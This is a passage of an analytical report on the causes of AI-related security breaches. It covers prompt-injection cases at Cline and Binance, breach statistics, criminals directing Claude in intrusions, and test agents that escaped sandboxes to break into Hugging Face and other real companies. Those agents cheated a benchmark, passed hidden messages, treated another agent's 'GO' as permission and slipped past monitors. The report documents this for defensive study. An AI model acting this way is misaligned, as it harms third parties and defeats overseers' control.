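The attack on Cline also needed ordinary mistakes, and it closely resembled the one on Nx. In both, an outsider wrote the title of a contribution, an automated job with too many permissions processed it, and the attacker obtained an npm token. The computer ran the title itself as a command at Nx, while at Cline a model read the title and ran commands because of it. A programmer can completely fix the flaw at Nx by passing the title to the command as data, much as a parameterised query does for a database. No such fix exists for a model, so Cline's developers removed the agent. They could also have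 kept it but removed its ability to run commands, which it did not need for sorting bug reports.

Nx and Cline now use a system in which npm accepts releases only from a particular build job, so there is no lasting token to steal. This would have stopped whoever used Cline's token eight days after the flaw became public. It might not stop an attacker whose code runs inside the release job.

OpenClaw is legitimate software, and no thefts from people who installed it this way are publicly known. The harm was low because of what the attacker chose to install. The attacker could have used the same token to publish a script like the one in Nx.

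### How $6.3 billion left Binance

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, but North Korea denies the accusation (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). Binance published its own account on 3 November.

The Binance heist began in June, when an engineer on the company's wallet team clicked on a malicious search advertisement and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, quotes Binance as saying that it noticed the compromise, replaced the computer and changed the related credentials. But the attackers had already learned what the engineer's job was and who his colleagues were.

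In September, someone claiming to be a project director used a genuine recruitment site to contact a different engineer, who was looking for a new job. After interviews with an invented company, the engineer downloaded a coding test onto his work computer. When he set up the test, it ran malware that replaced part of a real programming tool and received commands from the attackers. The computer's security software did not detect the malware.

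On 20 October the attackers used this computer, together with one of Binance's internal AI tools, to take over the computers of two wallet engineers. One was the engineer from June. On his computer they found a token for deploying containers, which are packaged programs that run on a company's servers. On the evening of 29 October, working from the other engineer's computer, they used the token to deploy a container and ran a script against the service that signs Binance's transfers.

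The attackers made their first transfers at 20:05 UTC and within four minutes had taken 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, from five hot wallets (wallets connected to the internet). According to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), a Reuters report, Binance suspended withdrawals, but this alone could not stop every transfer. Its staff had to devise new procedures for revoking the attackers' authorisations, and the last theft came nearly four hours after the first. By 3 November about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted, leaving roughly $3.4 billion unrecovered.

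The attackers got the signing service to use the wallets' private keys for them, and do not seem to have stolen the keys. This makes the service a confused deputy, although it was ordinary software rather than an AI agent.

Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Muncaster that firms need controls on what staff can download and run on work laptops, and on staff permissions. He conceded that developers' laptops are among the hardest to lock down. Controls on the deployment token may have been a better way to stop the attack, because they would have mattered however the attackers reached the machine. Requiring a second engineer to approve any new program near the signing service might also have worked, unless that engineer's computer was one of the three the attackers already controlled.

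### What the AI tool did

Binance's account, as reported, does not explain how the AI tool helped the attackers reach two more computers. The tool may have had wide access to staff machines, and the attackers may have used it by posing as the engineer whose computer they controlled. That would be excessive permission without injection. They might instead have planted text for the tool to read while working for the wallet engineers, which would be indirect prompt injection. Or the tool may have had a conventional flaw, such as a missing check on who was using it.

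Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. This fits the first and third explanations a little better, but a sensible company would also tighten access after a prompt injection.

The gap matters because Binance's loss is much larger than any other here, so whether injection contributed to most of the financial harm depends on what happened on 20 October. Even if injection did occur that day, the attackers had already broken into the company by other means and still needed the token to reach the wallets.

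Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that the new element in the theft was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. The other steps involved a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and he says "none of it required a model". In his view, security specialists have spent years asking what hackers can do with AI models, but few have asked what hackers can do with a target company's own AI tools.

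Cybore sells a system for detecting suspicious activity on video calls, so a story about a fake interview is good publicity for it. But Segal's main recommendation does not require his product. He advises running unvetted code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. He also says anyone offering a reliable way to spot a fake employer is guessing. Coding interviews normally involve downloading and running someone else's code, so being asked to do this is not in itself a warning sign.

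His list of ordinary steps matches Binance's account. He calls this the first large incident in which the question of the victim's own AI tools appears in the public record, but malware had used such tools in the Nx incident fourteen months earlier, so his claim holds only if Nx does not count as large. It is unclear whether the attackers could have reached the wallet engineers' computers without the AI tool. If they could not, the tool was as necessary to the theft as the fake interview.

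Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, put more weight on attackers' use of AI. He said after the theft that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). Ingham (2026) reports in *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day* that Zhao later gave that figure to the Oxford Union. Zhao was talking about hacking in general, not answering Segal. The published accounts of Binance's investigation do not identify any AI system of the attackers' own. The attackers may have used one to write messages or code without leaving evidence, but that is a guess.

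The day before Binance published its findings, a South Korean lawyer, 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, thought it likely that the attackers had used AI hacking tools, since they had broken into one of the best-defended exchanges in the world. The fake interview weakens this inference, because it let them avoid many of those defences. His question about how a single laptop could lead to the withdrawal system is still relevant. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, expects AI to make such thefts much worse, which is compatible with Segal's account of this one.

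The employees' own use of AI played a smaller part in the hack than the headline of Landymore (2026) suggests, *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*. ("Vibe coding" means having an AI system write software from a description.) Landymore points out that the engineer in June was trying to install a popular AI coding tool when he got the tampered copy of Homebrew, but the attackers could have advertised a fake version of any program that engineers want. The malware that let them into the network in September came from a job interview.

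### Which breaches come to light

Outsiders could see some of the damage in all five cases. Cryptocurrency transfers are public, so anyone could watch the money leave Binance. The Nx script posted its victims' secrets on GitHub, where researchers counted them. The altered version of Cline was in a public registry, and Wiz could open Moltbook's database. The Drift thief used the accounts of hundreds of companies on the same platform, which left a pattern investigators could find.

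An email that gets one company's assistant to forward a contract would produce none of these signs, and the company might never notice. If it did, it could often keep quiet, depending on the law and on whose data it had lost. Known breaches therefore probably overrepresent attacks on widely shared software and underrepresent small thefts from single companies. An assistant that reads its owner's email is well suited to these small thefts.

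Victims also write much of the record themselves. In its account, Binance stresses how advanced the attackers' methods were and says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks earlier in the year. It is vaguer about why an engineer's computer held a token that could lead to the wallets. Binance has hired Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates breaches, and two other firms to review its security (Bulusu, 2026, *Binance taps Google's Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach*). Their findings could settle what the AI tool did, if Binance publishes them.

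Companies can only disclose what their staff tell them. Segal points out that an engineer who suspects that a job interview was fake has a reason to stay silent, since reporting it means admitting to job-hunting on a work laptop. He does not claim that this happened at Binance. He suggests that employers promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake. An employee who switched off an agent's permission prompts and then saw the agent do something odd would have a similar reason to stay silent.

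Even an open and thorough investigation can miss a prompt injection. An attacker who uses a stolen token may leave a record of a connection from an unfamiliar address, and a poisoned package leaves a file, but an injected agent uses its normal access. Unless the company logged what the model read, an investigator may blame carelessly granted permissions, often correctly, and look no further.

Publicity has the opposite effect, because breaches that involve AI systems attract journalists, and security companies that sell AI products readily explain these breaches to them. Cline's altered release was online for about eight hours and did little known damage, and few people outside the project would have heard of it if the attacker had obtained the token through a stolen password.

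## Surveys and counts of breaches

Five breaches can show how attackers got in, but establishing what causes most of the harm takes a count of many cases, with a cause recorded for each. Two annual reports come closest to this. Verizon, the telecommunications company, bases its report on records of breaches of every kind, collected from investigators, law enforcement and insurers. IBM sponsors a survey of organisations that have had a breach, which has covered the security of their AI systems since 2025. The figures in both reports are consistent with the claim that ordinary weaknesses cause most of the harm, but they do not prove it.

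### How attackers get into organisations

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025. Almost a hundred organisations contributed data, which Verizon converted to a common format. Verizon counts an event as a breach only if an unauthorised party definitely obtained data. If someone tricked an agent into deleting files without revealing them, Verizon would record an incident but not a breach.

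The table shows how attackers first got in, leaving out breaches that came from an insider's mistake or misuse of access.

| First way in | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 20% | 31% |
| Phishing | 16% | 16% |
| Abusing credentials | 22% | 13% |
| Pretexting (deceiving someone in a live exchange, often by phone) | Not listed separately | 6% |

Part of the fall in credential abuse comes from Verizon's new category for pretexting. Some pretexting cases also involve credentials, and without the new category the figure would have been 16%. The result also depends on which step of a breach Verizon counts. Attackers abused credentials at some stage in 39% of breaches, three times the share that began that way. In an attack like the one on Cline, a count of first steps would include the prompt injection but miss the stolen token.

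The four shares in the 2026 report add up to 66%, so at least a third of the breaches began in some other way. Verizon's format has seven broad categories of action, such as hacking, malware and error, none of them specific to AI systems. An investigator who found that an email had deceived a company's AI assistant would have to decide which category to use. If the investigator could not tell what had happened, Verizon would treat the cause as unknown and leave the case out of the relevant percentages. Injections that leave little evidence would therefore be undercounted, however many breaches Verizon collected.

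Verizon found that third parties had a role in 48% of breaches, up from 30% a year earlier. Its measure covers break-ins at suppliers that hold a customer's data or connect to its systems, and the Drift breach involved both. The measure also includes flaws in software that the victim bought, so a company that failed to install a supplier's patch can be counted both here and under exploited flaws. The 48% is therefore not the share of breaches caused by supply-chain attacks.

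Verizon traces many of the widely reported cloud breaches involving third parties to weak authentication or excessive privileges. In data from one of Verizon's research partners, half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions in suppliers' cloud systems remained unfixed after almost eight months. Verizon recommends paying special attention to the accounts that software uses, because it expects attackers to exploit them if companies adopt AI agents widely. This supports using ordinary controls to reduce future harm.

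It is weaker evidence about past harm from AI systems, because an attacker who exploits a flaw in a company's web server may never interact with an AI agent. The mix of causes also varies by industry. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026), 20% of breaches in healthcare and 38% in manufacturing began with an exploited flaw. The overall percentages therefore depend on who contributes records. Verizon's stated margin of error for breaches, 0.9 percentage points, covers chance variation but not this bias.

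### What IBM's respondents reported

IBM's figures are more directly relevant but come from a much smaller sample. IBM (2026) studied 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducted 3,558 interviews for the study, according to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026).

In the study, 21% of organisations, or about 126, experienced attacks on their own AI systems. Two other figures are easy to confuse with this one but measure different things. One in four malicious breaches involved attackers who used AI, often to impersonate people. "Shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff used without approval, played a part in security incidents at 43% of organisations.

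That was up from 13% of 600 organisations the year before (IBM, 2025). Each year's study uses a different sample, so the increase does not show that the same companies became less secure. Companies may also have had more AI systems to attack. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) describes the category as covering the compromise of AI systems, training data or infrastructure, so it could include the theft of training data with a stolen password.

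Among the organisations with an AI-related breach, 27% reported compromised applications, plug-ins or APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data), and 27% reported badly configured cloud services. IBM's press release calls these the most common causes. Emerging Europe, which examined the report in more detail, calls them types of incident. The difference matters because "compromised plug-in" describes what the attacker took over but not how, which could have been through a stolen password, a malicious update or a prompt injection.

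The same study also includes prompt injection as a type. It must have been less common than the two leading types, at 27% each, so fewer than about 34 organisations reported it. Those two types together account for at most 54% of the AI-related breaches, and less if some organisations reported both. Even if ordinary weaknesses caused all those cases, they would make up only a narrow majority of the breaches.

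The types of incident rank differently by cost. In IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), prompt injection is the second most expensive, at an average of $5.89 million. Model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training data from a model's answers, is the most expensive, at $6.07 million. Emerging Europe reports averages of $5.25 million for cloud misconfigurations and $4.37 million for compromised applications, APIs and plug-ins.

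These averages allow a rough comparison of total harm. In every 100 AI-related breaches, 27 compromises of connected software at $4.37 million each would cost $118 million. Prompt injection would have to account for about 20 of the 100 to cost as much, and about 24 to match cloud misconfigurations. It could therefore have cost more than either of these types, but not more than the two combined, unless many breaches fell into both types.

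The data are too weak to support much more than that. Ponemon estimated the costs from interviews, not financial records, and there were so few injection cases that a single very expensive one could noticeably change the average. The researchers chose the sample by judgement and think it leans towards organisations with mature security programmes. IBM also sells identity and encryption products, as Emerging Europe points out, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that companies' main problem is how they manage access.

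### When a missing control is not the cause

IBM's best-known figure from 2025 is that 97% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls. The 2026 figure was 92%. Interpreting either figure requires knowing how many organisations without such a breach also lacked these controls. If 92% of them did in 2026, the breached organisations were no more likely than others to lack the controls.

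In IBM's 2026 study, only 40% of organisations reported using access controls on AI models and data, or about 241 with controls and 361 without. Of the 126 that had an AI-related breach, about 10 had controls and 116 did not. The rate of AI-related breaches was therefore about 4% among organisations with controls and 32% among those without, a nearly eightfold difference.

This suggests that the controls, or something that goes with them, protect AI systems. But a company that restricts access to its models probably also patches its servers and trains its staff, which could explain part of the difference. IBM's interviewers also ask whether the controls were "proper" after a breach, when people may judge them more harshly. Every organisation in the study had suffered a breach of some kind, so the study cannot show how common the controls are among companies that avoided one.

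A control can prevent a breach only if the attacker would have had to get past it. Emerging Europe reports that the controls in IBM's study include multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and role-based access, a form of least privilege. A second login check would not have protected Cline, because the attacker never logged in to the agent that sorted bug reports. Preventing the agent from running commands would have stopped the attack, and that might well count as access control in a survey too. Some of the 92% could therefore be victims of prompt injection who lacked a control that would not have helped them.

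### Counting research papers instead of incidents

Another approach is to sort known weaknesses in agents by cause. Public catalogues of software flaws are a poor source for this because developers often fix a prompt injection route without publishing an advisory. Research papers are easier to collect, but they cover the weaknesses that interest researchers.

Chu sorted 116 papers on agent security by the part of the system they concern and how quickly an attack takes effect. Some papers fitted more than one category, so there were 144 entries. Only nine entries (6.3%) concerned slow or dormant attacks on groups of agents, their outside suppliers or the arrangements for overseeing them. Chu considers these the most severe threats, so the low number is a sign that researchers have neglected them, not that the risk is low.

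The search also left out most advisories from suppliers, talks at hacking conferences and reports by teams hired to attack products, where many flaws in real agents first become public. Chu did all the sorting alone and does not claim any single count is exact. The survey is useful for finding gaps in research, but a large number of papers on prompt injection would not mean that it causes a large share of losses.

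### Why past shares may not last

In an appendix to Verizon's report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue warns against reading shares of breaches as probabilities. Ransomware, which locks data until the victim pays, was present in 48% of breaches, but that does not mean a company has a 48% chance of being hit by it. Similarly, if prompt injection caused a small share of breaches, that would not mean the risk is small for a company with a powerful agent.

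Suppose that each year 5% of 10,000 companies have an ordinary breach, and 2% of the companies with an agent that can read private data and send messages lose data to an injection. These rates are invented, but they show how much the number of injection losses depends on how many companies have such an agent.

| Companies with such an agent | Ordinary breaches | Losses from injection | Injection's share |
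|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 2 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 20 | 3.8% |
| 5,000 | 500 | 100 | 16.7% |

Each agent is equally risky in all three rows. Injection's share is low in the first row because few companies had anything to attack, but someone who saw only that row might conclude that injection hardly matters. This is the base-rate problem. Predicting future losses requires the risk per agent and the number of agents with that kind of access, and a tally of past breaches provides neither.

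Adoption has been changing quickly. Verizon found that the share of employees who regularly used AI on work devices rose from 15% to 45% in a year, although most of that use may have involved chatbots with little access to company systems. Half of the organisations in IBM's 2026 study already used AI agents to look for or respond to threats. Claude Code's auto mode became the default on several plans only in August 2026, after both studies' periods had ended. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) notes that the company's data predate the latest advances in AI models.

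Organisations in IBM's study took an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach. At that pace, a company whose assistant began leaking data in September 2026 would not contain the breach until the following May.

Injection's share may not grow as fast as the table shows. Every new agent needs credentials, and according to Baker Donelson, only 46% of organisations in IBM's study secure the accounts and keys that software uses in AI workflows. More agents could therefore mean more ordinary breaches as well as more injections. Newer models also resist injection better in tests, which would lower the risk per agent if attackers did not improve as fast.

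### Percentages without a baseline

Marketing material often gives much more dramatic figures. The web page for AstraBastion's *State of AI Security 2026* (2026) announces a 340% increase in prompt injection attacks and an analysis of more than 10,000 AI security incidents. The page does not give the starting number or the dates compared, and it does not define an attack, so the increase could consist entirely of failed attempts. Google also gave no counts for its 32% rise in malicious injections, but it did give the dates and describe its method.

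Another claim is that prompt injection is present in 73% of AI deployments. "Present" might mean that testers managed to inject an instruction into 73% of the systems they examined, in which case the figure may even be too low, since skilled testers have found a way past nearly every model given enough attempts. It might also mean that attackers had tried to inject one, or that the systems' owners had lost something. A 73% rate of loss would contradict almost everything known about actual breaches. Neither percentage can be used as evidence of harm until someone finds the original study and checks what it counted.

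## Reports of AI systems carrying out intrusions

In IBM's 2026 study, attackers used AI in one in four malicious breaches, but that figure does not measure how much of the work the AI did. The companies that make the models know more, because they can read customers' requests and the models' responses. They have reported on criminals and spies who directed a model against chosen targets. Since July 2026, they have also reported that models being tested broke into real companies' systems, although nobody had told the models to attack those companies.

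Few of these intrusions involved prompt injection. A criminal who directs a model is its user, and under Willison's definitions, talking a model out of its safety rules is jailbreaking rather than prompt injection. The reports are still relevant to the claim about ordinary weaknesses because they describe how the AI gained access.

### Extortion and espionage with Claude Code

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations in about a month. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish their files instead of using ransomware. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin.

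Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, extracted passwords and disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools. It also read the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The criminal had given Claude Code a file of preferred methods, with a cover story about authorised security testing. Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a detector for this kind of activity. The company did not report how many victims paid.

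Anthropic has described the human's role in different ways. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop. In November the company wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop" and that the intrusions had begun with compromised remote-access connections. Both descriptions can be true if the criminal set the direction and Claude did the technical work at every stage, but "end-to-end" does not measure how independently Claude acted.

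Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks by a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms. Their software also divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, such as checking whether a password worked.

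Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, and the choice of which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

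By those figures, the humans contributed about 1% to 14% of the working time. That share is a poor measure of how much they mattered, because a two-minute approval can decide whether an attack happens. Anthropic inferred its own percentage from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and does not explain what it counted as a unit of work.

Claude's mistakes slowed the spies down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting credentials that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The spies therefore had to check everything, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It is unclear how many intrusions failed because of these errors, how many because of the targets' defences and how many because Anthropic banned accounts as it found them over ten days.

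### How much the developers' logs can prove

Anthropic's November report doesn't name the victims or include technical traces, such as the attackers' network addresses, that other security teams could look for in their own records. These omissions matter more than usual when the attacks are carried out by a model that invents results, because a theft recorded in its logs may never have happened. Anthropic says it validated the successful intrusions but doesn't explain how.

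Another doubt, raised by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is that Anthropic can see only the misuse of its own models, and skilled attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid being watched. Anthropic acknowledges this limit but thinks the pattern is probably similar for other leading models, which is a reasonable but unverified guess. The company also has conflicting interests in publishing these reports, because they advertise Claude's capabilities but reveal that its safeguards failed to stop the early stages of the attacks.

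Anthropic has since published more information that others can check. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), released in September, lists technical traces for several cases. For one case, it also cites a July Microsoft report that describes the same method of stealing data through hotel Wi-Fi.

### What attackers did with AI in 2026

Anthropic's September report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they are not typical. People used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models in the cyberattacks. Anthropic found no cyberattacks that used its most capable models, Fable and Mythos.

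| Attacker | Targets | Work done by AI | Decisions made by people | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | More than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Phishing, rebuilding malware, sorting stolen data | Each target | Over 300,000 identity records from one agency, mail from at least eight organisations |
| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group | Software providers, an airline, an energy company and others | Nearly all the work in one large theft | General goals and ransom demands | Data on about 200 customers of one software provider |
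| Chinese-speaking group in Hunan | About 50 organisations | Scouting networks, searching for unknown flaws | Hands-on direction of break-ins | Student records, citizen records, access to a retailer's systems |
| French-speaking activist | 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics | Scouting, reviewing code, writing attack tools | Targets and what to publish | Internal access to at least 14 |
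| Russian-speaking criminal | Hotel-booking and financial companies, then about 30 AI companies | Testing websites for flaws without supervision | Target lists | About 26 gigabytes from one company, AI keys from another |

Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions began with stolen or exposed credentials. One member of the group downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys that programmers had left in the code. An ordinary script can do that search, but using the keys is harder because each one opens a different, unfamiliar system. The criminals left that part to the AI. In one case, they went from a stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

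Some attackers found ways to cope with the models' errors. The criminal who attacked AI companies had agents retest each finding before it went into a report, and the Hunan group told its agents to supply evidence for every flaw they claimed to have found. Anthropic says that a human directed every step in several of the most serious cases, so more autonomy did not necessarily mean more harm.

The typical attacker used AI for less ambitious work. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds of the users had asked Claude for help with malware, while only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Guru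 and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. They included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, which may over-represent busier attackers.

### Prompt injection as a way to steal AI keys

The September report does describe prompt injection in attacks on companies that build AI products. The Russian-speaking criminal put malicious instructions into an AI vendor's automated evaluation system, which then exposed the credentials it held, including keys to several AI providers' services. The criminal used the stolen keys to continue the attack at the victim's expense, and tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in about four days.

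Anthropic does not call that case "prompt injection", although the description fits. It uses the term when describing several other attackers, who stole keys from services built on LiteLLM, a tool for sending requests to different AI models.

These thefts had real victims, so the attack on Cline was not unique. They are also the clearest sign that criminals will use prompt injection when it gets them something they can sell or use. A stolen AI key can be resold, or used to run further attacks that are billed to its owner and look like the owner's work. But an ordinary weakness contributed here too, because the evaluation system held keys that the vendor used for its live products. Without those keys, the criminal would have gained much less from the same instructions. Anthropic does not say how many companies lost keys this way or what it cost them, so these cases do not show what share of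 the harm comes from injection.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

The best-documented intrusion by an AI system had no human attacker. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests of several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to attack a piece of software to retrieve a secret answer. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, and it had reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. An unreleased research model carried out most of the intrusion.

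The agents found flaws in a service that their sandboxes shared, and used the service to leave each other messages and reach the internet. They then searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. On 10 July, one agent found 14 credentials that their owners had exposed publicly. The credentials were for Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents used them, along with some previously unknown flaws, to run their own programs on Hugging Face's servers.

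Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) cites OpenAI's technical report for the scale of the intrusions. The agents ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. According to SiliconANGLE, the attack on Hugging Face took one weekend, and investigators reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the logs.

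The agents were trying to cheat on the benchmark. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the secret answer, which was easy to work out from code on the internet. But they had read that the benchmark also checked whether an agent had used the intended flaw, so they kept looking for a full solution. OpenAI's version did not make this check, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

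One exchange closely resembles prompt injection. An agent reasoned that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. The second agent had no authority to give permission, so its message was untrusted content. The message led the first agent to do something OpenAI had not asked for. Other agents read the same messages and refused to take part. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

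Several ordinary failings helped the agents. Hugging Face users had left credentials publicly accessible, and a machine underlying OpenAI's test environment had a recently disclosed flaw. OpenAI also missed early signs. One of its teams saw the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. In July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, the security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the shared service, but the managers in charge did not know about the messages. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents were communicating and reaching the internet again.

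OpenAI uses software that reads its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not switched it on for these tests. The company says the current version of the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, and the next one may look different. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever models this capable use tools in training or testing. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI has also isolated its sandboxes more strictly. In August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

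Little evidence was available at first. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details and that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. OpenAI promised a technical report and published it on 26 August, after the security company CrowdStrike had helped check the findings. On the same day, two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour. Hugging Face had also given its own account. Outsiders therefore have much better grounds for believing this case than the reports about spies and criminals, in which most victims are anonymous.

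Hugging Face said, according to Fortune (2026), that its staff first tried to fight the attack with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, whose safeguards blocked much of the work because it looked like hacking. The staff then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

### Intrusions during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations. In each test, Claude had to find a secret on a fictional company's network. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

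In the first incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company that scans packages for malware, and Claude used that company's credentials to go further into its systems. In the third, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

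Anthropic says that Claude used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login, and did not exploit complex flaws. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. If companies can miss a break-in by a model that makes no attempt to hide it, breach records probably omit many intrusions by people who conceal their activity.

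In July, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures in the model's values, because Claude seemed to believe it was in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that interpretation on 9 September and now says that Claude's reasoning was biased towards the conclusion that let it continue, and that Claude behaved recklessly.

The change is based partly on experiments with Mythos 5. When researchers showed the model individual results from the incident without the surrounding context, it was much more likely to recognise that they came from a real system. When they reran the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about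 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

The unreleased model stopped its attack after concluding that its target was real, and in July Anthropic took this as an encouraging sign. When researchers later reran the incident from various points, the model usually continued the attack.

Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of runs that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as severe. METR has agreed to investigate all four. The UK AI Security Institute has reported a separate incident from its own tests of Mythos 5. Anthropic had not yet assessed that incident as of September.

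The revision shows that evidence of this kind can be misread. Anthropic had complete logs, including the model's written reasoning, and still misjudged at first why its model had acted as it did. When Anthropic tried a new monitor on the records, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. This failure is relevant to OpenAI's plans, which depend heavily on monitors that read a model's reasoning.

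Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company now also runs a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test or unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

### Unintended actions on real websites

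Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers less serious behaviour. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained data that was supposed to require a token or a fee, and evaded limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

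Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, saying it had seen someone who matched the description. The form accepted messages from anyone, as a tip form must, so a model with web access could fill it in without hacking.

Anthropic told the agencies, briefed the White House and says the cases had minimal impact. It withheld the organisations' names and many details, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders cannot judge the impact. Its main remedy was an ordinary control, cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). That protects the public from models under test, but many of Anthropic's customers use Claude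 because it can browse the web and fill in forms.

### Known attacks at a lower price

Anthropic's reports on criminals mostly describe old methods. Guru and colleagues recorded 13,873 malicious actions by the 832 accounts, all of which fit categories in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. The September report calls the attacks "familiar" and lists stolen credentials, unpatched devices, exposed services, SQL injection and phishing.

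The fit with the catalogue is weaker evidence than it seems. Its categories are so broad that an attack on a previously unknown flaw can go under the same heading as an attack on a ten-year-old one. The catalogue also has no entry for an AI system that links many steps together and chooses the next one itself. Guru and colleagues think this autonomy distinguished the November 2025 espionage campaign, which used no more techniques (30) than some low-risk accounts but received the highest possible risk score.

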